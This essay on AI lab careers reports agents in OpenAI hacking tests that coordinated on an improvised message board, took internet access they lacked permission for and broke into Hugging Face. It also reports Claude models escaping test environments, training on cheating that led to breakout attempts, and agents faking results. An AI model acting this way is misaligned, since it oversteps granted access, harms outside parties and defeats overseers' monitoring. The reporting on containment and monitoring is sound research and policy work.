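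Roughly 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily moved from pre-training or reinforcement learning to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic published this account on 31 August with its response to the summer's incidents, but the effort had begun three months before those incidents.

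Staff reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data. They also set the company's computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and retired old systems that many teams shared. A security team changed what researchers and product engineers worked on, which is more authority than OpenAI's testing staff have over a launch, although a change that large presumably needed the executives' consent.

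Anthropic acknowledges that the effort neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. That summer, hacking tests, which are done without many of a model's usual protections, went wrong at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had warnings weeks before its agents attacked anyone outside the company. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 4 July agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and had rebuilt the service by 8 July. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests. The leaders handling the outage hadn't recognised that the company was losing control of these tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*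 (2026), they hadn't realised that agents were communicating with one another, or what this implied.

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to search security records for signs of trouble. Its staff worked round the clock to remove the intruder, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company knew that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose model it was.

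Hugging Face, a much smaller company than OpenAI, detected the attack by OpenAI's agents several days before OpenAI did. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity involving credentials. Staff began stopping the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk that OpenAI gave in August, OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

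OpenAI led the investigation, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked its understanding of what the agents had done. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to cover only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the missed warnings in May and the response after 19 July, so the public depends mostly on OpenAI to explain why it reacted so late. OpenAI did publish findings that embarrassed it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses OpenAI's report to describe the warnings that the company missed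 or failed to act on.

Some of the causes had little to do with security in the usual sense. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no known solution. About 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. Instead of giving up, the agents looked for answers in places they had no permission to enter. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution before testing begins.

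OpenAI already monitored its models' written reasoning in much of its training and coding work, but not in these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident.

### What changed at the labs

OpenAI encrypted the research model mainly responsible and cut off researchers' access to it. The company paused some training and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. In July it had already acknowledged that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It then required monitoring of all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. By November the company was monitoring every internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI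 tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. These may turn out to be the most useful changes. Somebody had seen the problem in May, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it in July, and a better monitor alone would not have fixed that.

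OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a misconfiguration at an outside evaluator left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests too. It then introduced a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person. At the end of November it delayed its next model by six weeks for more work on security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

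Anthropic suspects that the models tried to escape containment because its training had rewarded cheating. To test this, researchers trained a model on 80 tasks on which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, misbehaved less. Another language model supplied the responses of the systems under attack, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model will try than of what it can achieve. If Anthropic is right, keeping agents within bounds is partly a job for alignment researchers, and security staff have to work closely with them.

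### Working conditions

Security staff usually take turns being on call because incidents can happen outside office hours. OpenAI opened its first incident on the Sunday of the Independence Day weekend, and the alert two weeks later also came on a Sunday. Hugging Face has since improved its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts adds to the pressure on staff, because an unnecessary pause wastes expensive computing time and annoys colleagues, while a missed alarm could lead to another break-in. When Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes mistakenly dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the tasks in use.

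Some of the work involves suspecting colleagues. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, a guide for applicants to its security team, describes a group that handles outside attacks and insider threats. Security staff could also be insider threats, since they may know where the defences are weak. They should therefore expect restrictions on what they can access and whom they can discuss it with.

A background check is normal for a job with this much access, and applicants can reasonably ask what it covers and whether the company repeats it. For a government clearance, the state investigates the applicant, and the United States generally grants clearance only to citizens. If labs get the classified assessments that Rosen wants, more security posts may require clearance, which would exclude many foreign researchers who could work on alignment at the same company.

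Publishing is a small part of most security jobs. The result of a good week may be a repaired server and a confidential note about it. OpenAI's August report on the Hugging Face incident listed only "OpenAI" as the author, so the people who did the work can't point to it as an academic would point to a paper. Some do speak at conferences, and OpenAI presented its timeline at Black Hat, a large security conference, three weeks before the full report. But someone who hopes to return to a university might have very little to show a hiring committee after a few years of excellent security work.

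### Security research at a university

Academic security researchers build their reputations by finding flaws. They usually tell the maker first and allow time for a fix before publishing. Saurabh Bagchi, a computer scientist at Purdue University, argues in *Is AI Security Work Best Done In Academia or Industry?* (Communications of the ACM) that the freedom to do this is the greatest advantage of a university post. He believes companies often forbid staff to look for flaws in products that make money. He admits that real improvements nearly always require cooperation with industry, because somebody has to add the fix to the product.

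Bagchi overstates how restricted staff are in what they can investigate, at least for security teams. Anthropic has its unreleased models try to escape from its sandboxes so that staff can find and fix the weaknesses, though the company still decides who hears about the results.

Academics can choose their targets, within limits. They can do almost anything to an open-weight model on their own computers, but testing a model through a company's service may break the terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns that researchers acting in good faith risk losing their accounts. That brief compares models as old as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the companies' policies may have changed since. A professor who tested a lab's security by trying to steal its model weights would be committing a crime unless the lab had agreed.

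Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. University groups that study real attacks may also need to use open-weight models.

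### Does security work help whatever one thinks of the employer?

80,000 Hours argues that people in certain roles, including information security, can reduce risk even if their company as a whole is making the world more dangerous. The argument is persuasive for work that prevents the theft of model weights. Someone who considers OpenAI careless has even more reason to keep its models away from criminals, who would remove the remaining safeguards. The argument also applies to accidents, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and better containment would have protected people who never agreed to the risk.

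One objection is that good security helps a lab keep developing AI. OpenAI restarted its tests in July because its staff had repaired the service, and safety frameworks allow more dangerous models once protections are adequate. A person who thinks the company should stop may not want to help it continue. But the strictest protections would probably slow development, so a security engineer who insists on them could slow the company more than an outside critic could.

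Security staff also protect commercial secrets. A cheaper way to train a model may be very valuable to a competitor but have little effect on anyone's safety. RAND warns that leaks of some research methods could make dangerous capabilities easier to obtain, so protecting those methods serves the public. But the same access controls usually cover both kinds of secret, so the engineer who builds them can't protect only the ones she cares about.

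The most serious difficulty is that secrecy can keep out people who check on the lab. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A conscientious security officer might well object, because giving each outsider that much access creates another possible route for theft.

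Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. In the institute's *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, she points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also care about intellectual property. Her comparison works well for trade secrets, but model weights are much easier to copy than a reactor. Outside investigators could therefore work on the lab's own computers, where security staff can prevent copying without deciding what the investigators may conclude.

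Much therefore depends on how an employer uses its security rules. The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»* reports that OpenAI has since dismissed three safety researchers over its rules on confidential information, and that one of them says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

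The case for doing security work at any lab is strongest for engineers who protect model weights or contain AI agents. It is weaker for people who investigate insiders, because they may have to identify employees who spoke to outside evaluators as well as catch spies. Anyone who distrusts the company but wants such a job could ask before joining whether the team investigates contact with regulators and evaluators, and who outside the company can see its records after an incident.

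## Policy and economic research at OpenAI, and what may be published

Policy researchers and economists write partly for governments and other scholars, so an employer's control over publication affects them more than it affects security staff, who can do excellent work that nobody outside the company hears about. Disputes over publication at OpenAI are unusually well documented because several researchers explained, in public or to colleagues, why they were leaving.

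### What the job involves

Miles Brundage did policy research at OpenAI for more than six years. He had a doctorate from Arizona State University in the social study of science and technology, and had worked at Oxford and the US Department of Energy. In his last role, senior adviser for AGI readiness, he advised executives and the board on what the company still had to do before it could safely handle much more powerful AI.

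Brundage's teams also changed how OpenAI released models. He writes in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that they started the programme in which outsiders look for weaknesses in the company's models, and drove the work on its first several system cards. They published papers on the social effects of language models, the regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance (governing AI by controlling computing hardware).

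Economists have a narrower subject. An old OpenAI job posting, *Researcher, Economic Impacts*, describes a team that studies the economic effects of current systems and develops tools to predict those of future ones. In *The "How" and "Why"*, OpenAI's economists say they spend most of their time analysing data, writing reports and papers, and sharing the results. They study jobs, how firms adopt AI, and what might happen to economic power if AI begins to improve itself. They work with the US Department of Labor and the World Bank, among others. The company also publishes its own policy proposals, such as *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*.

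### What inside data can show

Governments can survey people about whether they use AI at work, but OpenAI has real-time records of what its customers do with it. Its economists combine these records with ordinary economic reasoning to assess what may happen to jobs.

In April 2026 OpenAI published *The AI jobs transition framework*, a study by its labour economist Alex Martin Richmond. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs often start from exposure, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do. OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, argued in an introduction quoted by Morningstar that exposure alone is "too blunt a measure" to predict which jobs will face disruption soon.

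The study therefore combines three factors. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* explains the one that depends on customer demand. If AI makes software cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that companies need more programmers. Cheaper chief executives wouldn't lead companies to hire more of them, because each company needs only one.

A textbook simplification, which isn't the study's own formula, shows how much this can matter. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *A*, and prices fall in proportion. Then

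employment after ÷ employment before = *A*^(ε − 1),

where ε (the elasticity of demand) measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If output per worker doubles and ε is 1.5, employment rises by about 41 per cent. If ε is 0.5, it falls by about 29 per cent. The technology is the same in both cases, so a measure of exposure would give both occupations the same score.

Richmond's study finds that 18 per cent of jobs face a high near-term risk from AI, and that some other jobs AI affects are more likely to be reorganised or to expand than to be lost. Any economist can dispute the reasoning about demand, but only OpenAI's staff can readily compare the forecast with what ChatGPT's users do at work. The study also gave the company both a warning and some reassurance to offer. Although 18 per cent is a large share, Morningstar presented the report as a sign that fears of a jobs apocalypse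 are overstated.

### Miles Brundage and AGI Readiness

Brundage left in October 2024 and gave three reasons, without ranking them. He had too little time for subjects he thought important, and so many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that it was, he said, "hard for me to publish on all the topics that are important to me". He also wanted to be less biased, and for readers to see him that way. Finally, he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

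He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits, but for him they had "become too much". He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He distinguished being ready today from being on track to be ready in time.

Brundage's departure also ended the AGI Readiness team. Its economists, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved to Chatterji's group, and its other members joined various teams. Brundage was helping to transfer some projects to a new Mission Alignment team under Josh Achiam. Another policy researcher, who had worked on dangerous capabilities and the possible sentience of AI, left soon afterwards because she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for that kind of work. Dissolving a team removes the manager whose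 job was to protect time for unusual questions, though it doesn't prove that the company disliked the team's conclusions.

OpenAI responded generously, by Brundage's account. It offered funding for his next project, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and assured him that it wouldn't ask to review his publications in return. He hadn't decided whether to accept, because the support might reduce his independence or appear to.

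Brundage still recommended OpenAI to most people who had the chance to work there, particularly in safety and security, but he thought policy research was more often better done elsewhere. This distinction is persuasive, because lawmakers have good reason to discount a paper on AI regulation when the writer's employer would have to follow the rules.

### Tom Cunningham and the economists

Tom Cunningham was an assistant professor in Stockholm and worked at Facebook and Twitter before he joined OpenAI's economic research team. There he co-wrote research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, a staff profile by METR, his current employer.

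He left OpenAI in September 2025, and *Wired* later reported on his farewell message to colleagues. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left. Anonymous sources told *Wired* that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred good news. One example was a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

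Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that it also puts AI into the world and so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Rob Friedlander, a spokesperson, denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji.

Kwon has a point, since a company that expects its product to eliminate jobs should do more than measure the losses. But his argument also gives managers a reason to judge a study by its consequences as well as its accuracy. A university economist who finds that AI is putting accountants out of work can publish without first proposing a remedy.

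Chatterji's reporting line adds to the worry. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane made his name in political damage control. An economist can do honest work under such a manager, but readers will reasonably wonder about results that help the company politically. Anthropic, by contrast, keeps its research institute separate from its lobbyists.

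A gloomy forecast doesn't prove that a company's economists are independent, because bad news can also serve the company. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has often warned that AI could automate large parts of office work, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. To judge independence, readers need to know whether the economists could have published the opposite result.

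Most of the evidence about Cunningham's case is second-hand, and his reported complaint was more about the team's role than any particular paper. Seven months after he left, OpenAI published Richmond's 18 per cent figure. This counts against the idea that the company refuses to discuss job losses at all, although the dispute was public by then and silence would have looked bad.

### Zoë Hitzig and advertising

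Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February 2026, the day OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a *New York Times* essay titled "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit".

She did not object to advertising itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepted that models are expensive to run and that ads bring in money. Her concern was what people had already told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs, which she called an "archive of human candor". She feared that a company using this archive to sell advertising could manipulate people in ways that would be hard to notice. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*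 reports that she mainly doubted whether OpenAI would keep its promises.

Before it began testing ads in ChatGPT, OpenAI had responded to such concerns by promising that ads would be labeled and wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. Hitzig was worried about later versions, once the company depended on the income. Neither a promise about the first version nor her resignation can show whether she was right, because she was predicting what OpenAI would do under pressure.

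Her case had little to do with publication review. She had helped shape pricing, but the company's leaders decided whether to sell ads. She also wrote that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, according to Madhyamam's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of Facebook-style drift*. Leaving let her say so in a newspaper, but she lost access to the records that would show whether ads were changing how ChatGPT treats its users.

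### How publication review works

Before a lab publishes a paper, colleagues check whether it reveals a security weakness, a valuable training method or private information about customers. OpenAI hasn't said publicly who gives final approval or how long the review usually takes. Brundage's description of reviews from many angles suggests that several departments can object, and each has more to lose from a damaging paper than to gain from a good one.

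Labs have good reasons to hold some work back, such as fixing a jailbreak before attackers can read about it, or keeping a training method from competitors. Holding back a sound result because it is embarrassing is much harder to justify. According to Fortune (2024), Sam Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner worked at Georgetown University, so the paper didn't need his approval, but an OpenAI employee facing the same criticism might well have dropped the subject.

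More is known about Google DeepMind's publication rules. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, summarises the purpose as preventing competitors from benefiting from DeepMind's research. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

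ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, citing current and former staff, reports that some DeepMind papers were never published. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing badly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A desire to beat OpenAI would not by itself explain withholding the work on OpenAI's weaknesses. Perhaps managers feared that publishing it would look like an attack and lead OpenAI to respond in kind.

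According to Willison, in *Career Update*, Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine learning systems, moved from DeepMind to Anthropic partly because he had met friction when trying to publish. Before writing about his choice, he talked to people at every level of Anthropic for more than twenty hours. In his own *Career Update*, Carlini reports that the company doesn't publish how it trains its best models or designs its products, but shares its safety research because it believes safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage. He was describing this rule as a newcomer. It is sensible, but hard to apply when the same technique makes a model both safer and more useful.

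DeepMind has not publicly relaxed its publication rules since 2025. Tom Hurd, whose firm Zeki Data tracks where AI researchers work, thinks the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two. Anthropic hired a quarter of those who left in the latest year. The timing fits Hurd's explanation, but staff also told Nolan about low morale and rivals' offers of cash and shares, so the publication rules are at most one cause among several.

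Google loosened a different restriction in autumn 2026. Some DeepMind contracts in Britain barred staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Two researchers who had resigned over Google's military work drew attention to the clause in October. Google then told staff it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. It also removed the lifelong part from contracts for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* points out that British law already voids such terms where they would prevent legally protected whistleblowing. That protection covers matters such as crimes and dangers to health, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary paper showing that Gemini is worse than its rivals.

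### Blocked, delayed or never begun

People who accuse a lab of suppressing research may mean that it refused to release a finished result, that it released the result late, or that nobody at the lab studied the question. The evidence for each of these problems is different.

The evidence is strongest for delay. The *Financial Times* reported a six-month delay rule at DeepMind, and the company defended its new policies. Six months is a long time in this field. OpenAI's team published its follow-up study of emergent misalignment about four months after outside researchers posted the first paper. If an employer had held that first paper for six months, OpenAI's team could not have built on it by then.

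DeepMind has probably refused to release some papers too, since several people have described this. But outsiders can't read those papers to judge whether the reviewers had good scientific reasons, and an author whose paper fails review may be too quick to blame politics. The evidence of refusals at OpenAI is thinner. Cunningham reportedly complained of advocacy, and anonymous colleagues described growing caution, but none of these accounts identifies a finished paper that the company blocked. OpenAI has also published some unflattering results, including its finding that an internal model had recommended suicide.

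The departures from OpenAI are most informative about the questions that researchers never got to study. Brundage had no time for subjects he cared about, and Hitzig thought the company had lost interest in hers. This may be ordinary, since every employer sets priorities, but leaving questions unstudied could easily distort public knowledge more than publication review does, because reviewers can only stop a paper that somebody has written. An economist who watches a colleague's study sit in review for months may choose a safer topic next time, without anyone telling her to. It is almost impossible to measure how often this happens, because there are no drafts of studies that nobody started.

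### The same problems at a university

Professors can publish without their employer's permission, but they need money and data. A funder that rejects a proposal can prevent a study as effectively as a manager can, and a researcher who depends on one company or foundation may avoid questions it would dislike. Brundage thought that both academic and commercial incentives were skewing research on how fast AI is progressing.

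He also found that academic work on compute governance lagged well behind industry. People inside the labs had realised that a model could perform better if it used more computing power while answering, and not only during training, but public analysis of what this meant for policy had barely begun. Academics may therefore not know which questions have become urgent, even if they are free to study any of them.

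OpenAI has three professors working part-time as economists in residence and three doctoral students as visiting researchers. Its Economic Research Exchange supports a first group of fourteen researchers or teams, at universities including Chicago, Yale and Berkeley, in what the company calls independent inquiry. Their topics include the effects of AI on work and firms, so these arrangements could help narrow the gap in academics' access to usage records.

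But OpenAI chooses who takes part, and an economist who hopes for another round has some reason not to annoy it. A tenured professor can manage that risk better than an employee, because if the company stops helping her, she still has a job and can turn to payroll records, surveys or government statistics. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on OpenAI's data is in a much weaker position, and should get a written guarantee of the right to publish before starting.

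## Company policy staff and California's AI safety laws

Cunningham complained that OpenAI's economists were turning into an advocacy arm, but advocacy is the job of a lab's public policy staff. They tell governments what the company wants and try to get it into law. California is a good place to study this work because its legislature considered three sets of AI safety rules between 2024 and 2026, and several of the labs' letters to the state are public.

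### What policy staff do

A California bill passes through committees in both houses, and legislators can change the text several times before the governor signs or vetoes it. Policy staff read each version and ask the company's lawyers, engineers and safety researchers what it would require them to do. They then propose amendments, brief legislators and their aides, and write the company's public statements. They also coordinate with trade associations, which lobby for many companies. Policy staff start with a position that executives have approved, whereas a policy researcher studying the same bill starts with a question and may reach an answer that her employer dislikes.

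Staff sometimes write the bill too. In autumn 2026 a draft federal AI law written by Anthropic reached the press. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see its proposals in the form of a bill, so it had shared a draft with a few congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI safety. The blogger thezvi, who quotes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the proposed federal rules were too weak to justify this, and worried that the draft would become the starting point for negotiations. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company, known for promoting safety, as on the defensive. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the part about state law.

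Policy staff have real influence over details because they write the drafts, but executives usually decide the company's position. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, signed the company's last letter on the first California bill, and OpenAI's letters came from its chief strategy officer and chief global affairs officer.

### SB 1047: Anthropic bargains and OpenAI opposes

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to a later summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), a developer would have needed, before training a model, a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the whole system down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have had to hire an outside auditor. Fines could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used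 in training, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

In July 2024 Anthropic's state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent the legislature seven pages of proposed changes to the bill. Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill but promised to support it if legislators made all the changes. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm occurs. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state might enforce the wrong ones. He wanted each company to write and publish its own protocol, with penalties for lying about it. If a catastrophe then happened, the quality of the protocol would help to decide whether the company was liable.

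Anthropic also asked legislators to drop both a rule requiring cloud companies to identify customers who buy large amounts of computing and the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator with broad powers. But the package wasn't simply a request for less regulation, because the liability rule could have cost Anthropic a great deal if one of its models had contributed to a disaster.

Legislators accepted many of the changes, and Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account (Los Angeles Times, 2024). The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version. Anthropic (2024) believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It still disliked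 the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred.

OpenAI opposed the bill the same day in a letter from Jason Kwon (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, since it was responsible for weapons and national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. This is mostly fair, because although Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing rules about weapons risks, he didn't identify a safety duty that OpenAI couldn't carry out. He also cited President Biden's executive order on AI as evidence that federal work was under way, but President Trump revoked that order five months later.

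Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He complained that it regulated models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. But he also rejected an argument close to OpenAI's main one, that California had no role in regulating threats to national security. OpenAI got the result it wanted, but largely for reasons other than its own, and it is hard to say how much its letter mattered. The veto left Anthropic, which had helped weaken the bill and then given it lukewarm approval, with no new obligations.

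### SB 53: a narrower law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by three academics and policy experts for recommendations. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their report. The law requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report serious incidents, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers or violations.

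In August 2025, OpenAI proposed a different route to compliance. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the European code and was working with the federal testing centre, so under this proposal it might have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

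The final text has a much stricter version of this idea. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept federal rules in place of the state's only if those rules are at least as strict and aim to reduce catastrophic risk. A voluntary testing agreement doesn't obviously qualify, and the text has no equivalent clause for the European code.

Industry did better on the rest of the bill. To satisfy opponents, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the companies with the heaviest duties. The committee's analysis called the result "very light-touch".

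Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the date on the narrowed text. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and other business groups wanted more amendments. OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California’s AI safety bill, SB 53* called the endorsement a rare and major win for the bill. Anthropic (2025) argued that competition could tempt labs to cut back their safety programmes and that a legal duty to disclose would prevent this. It also said the law would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Amodei told KQED that the company didn't want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

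Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was useful because legislators could point to a frontier lab that was willing to accept the law. But the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, and it was weaker than what Anthropic had said was necessary a year earlier. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei warned that transparency alone would let companies adopt very weak safety plans and face little more than public disapproval. He also wanted stronger incentives, such as liability for catastrophes. SB 53 has fines, but it lets each company decide what its plan contains and has no rule linking a bad plan to liability. Anthropic may have accepted this as the most Newsom would sign, or it may have become more comfortable with light regulation. Its public statements fit both explanations.

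SB 53 is a light rule, but it can still have some force. A large developer that ignores its own safety framework may now be breaking the law, whereas before SB 53 it would only have broken a promise. For instance, OpenAI is no longer the only one with the authority to ask whether it followed its Preparedness Framework while developing Astra.

### From 72 hours to 15 days

The deadline for reporting a safety incident shows what a lab can ask for and who benefits when the text changes.

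| Text | Time allowed to report |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | 15 days |
| SB 1047, after the August 2024 amendments | Anthropic's request not adopted |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Anthropic had proposed "increasing the time for reporting safety incidents from 72 hours to 15 days". Dempsey argued that a shorter deadline would probably distract the people dealing with the incident. SB 53 requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident". This doesn't prove that Anthropic's letter led to the 15-day deadline, because many people worked on the new bill in the intervening year.

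Every frontier developer, including OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 outright, gained twelve more days to report most incidents. This gave security staff more time to investigate before reporting to the state. Developers must still report emergencies quickly, but officials may learn later about incidents that seem less urgent at first and turn out to be important.

Dempsey's argument was reasonable, but events in 2026 weakened it. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face one day after discovering it, so a short notice within 72 hours was possible in that case, even though the full technical report took another five weeks. SB 53 also lets developers amend a report when they learn more, so an early report needn't be complete.

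Legislators also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, an amendment that was less visible than the deadline but probably mattered more. Unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control of a model now count only if they result in death or injury. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would have counted only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hugging Face had no right under these rules to hear from OpenAI that OpenAI's models had broken in.

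OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but it later asked California to go beyond the law's requirements and close part of this gap. It proposed that developers give prompt written notice to any organisation whose protected systems or confidential information their models access without permission.

### SB 813 and AB 1405: rules for auditors

In late August 2026, as part of a wider change at the company, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity and the monitoring of models during training and testing, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had recently introduced such measures itself, at great cost. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that smaller developers would find them harder to afford, so the rules could protect OpenAI from competition. He added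 that the protections might also be necessary.

Two bills on auditors were then close to becoming law. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, sets criteria for designating independent organisations that can assess AI systems. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state must open the register by 1 January 2029, and that from that date only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Bauer-Kahan said the industry shouldn't "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

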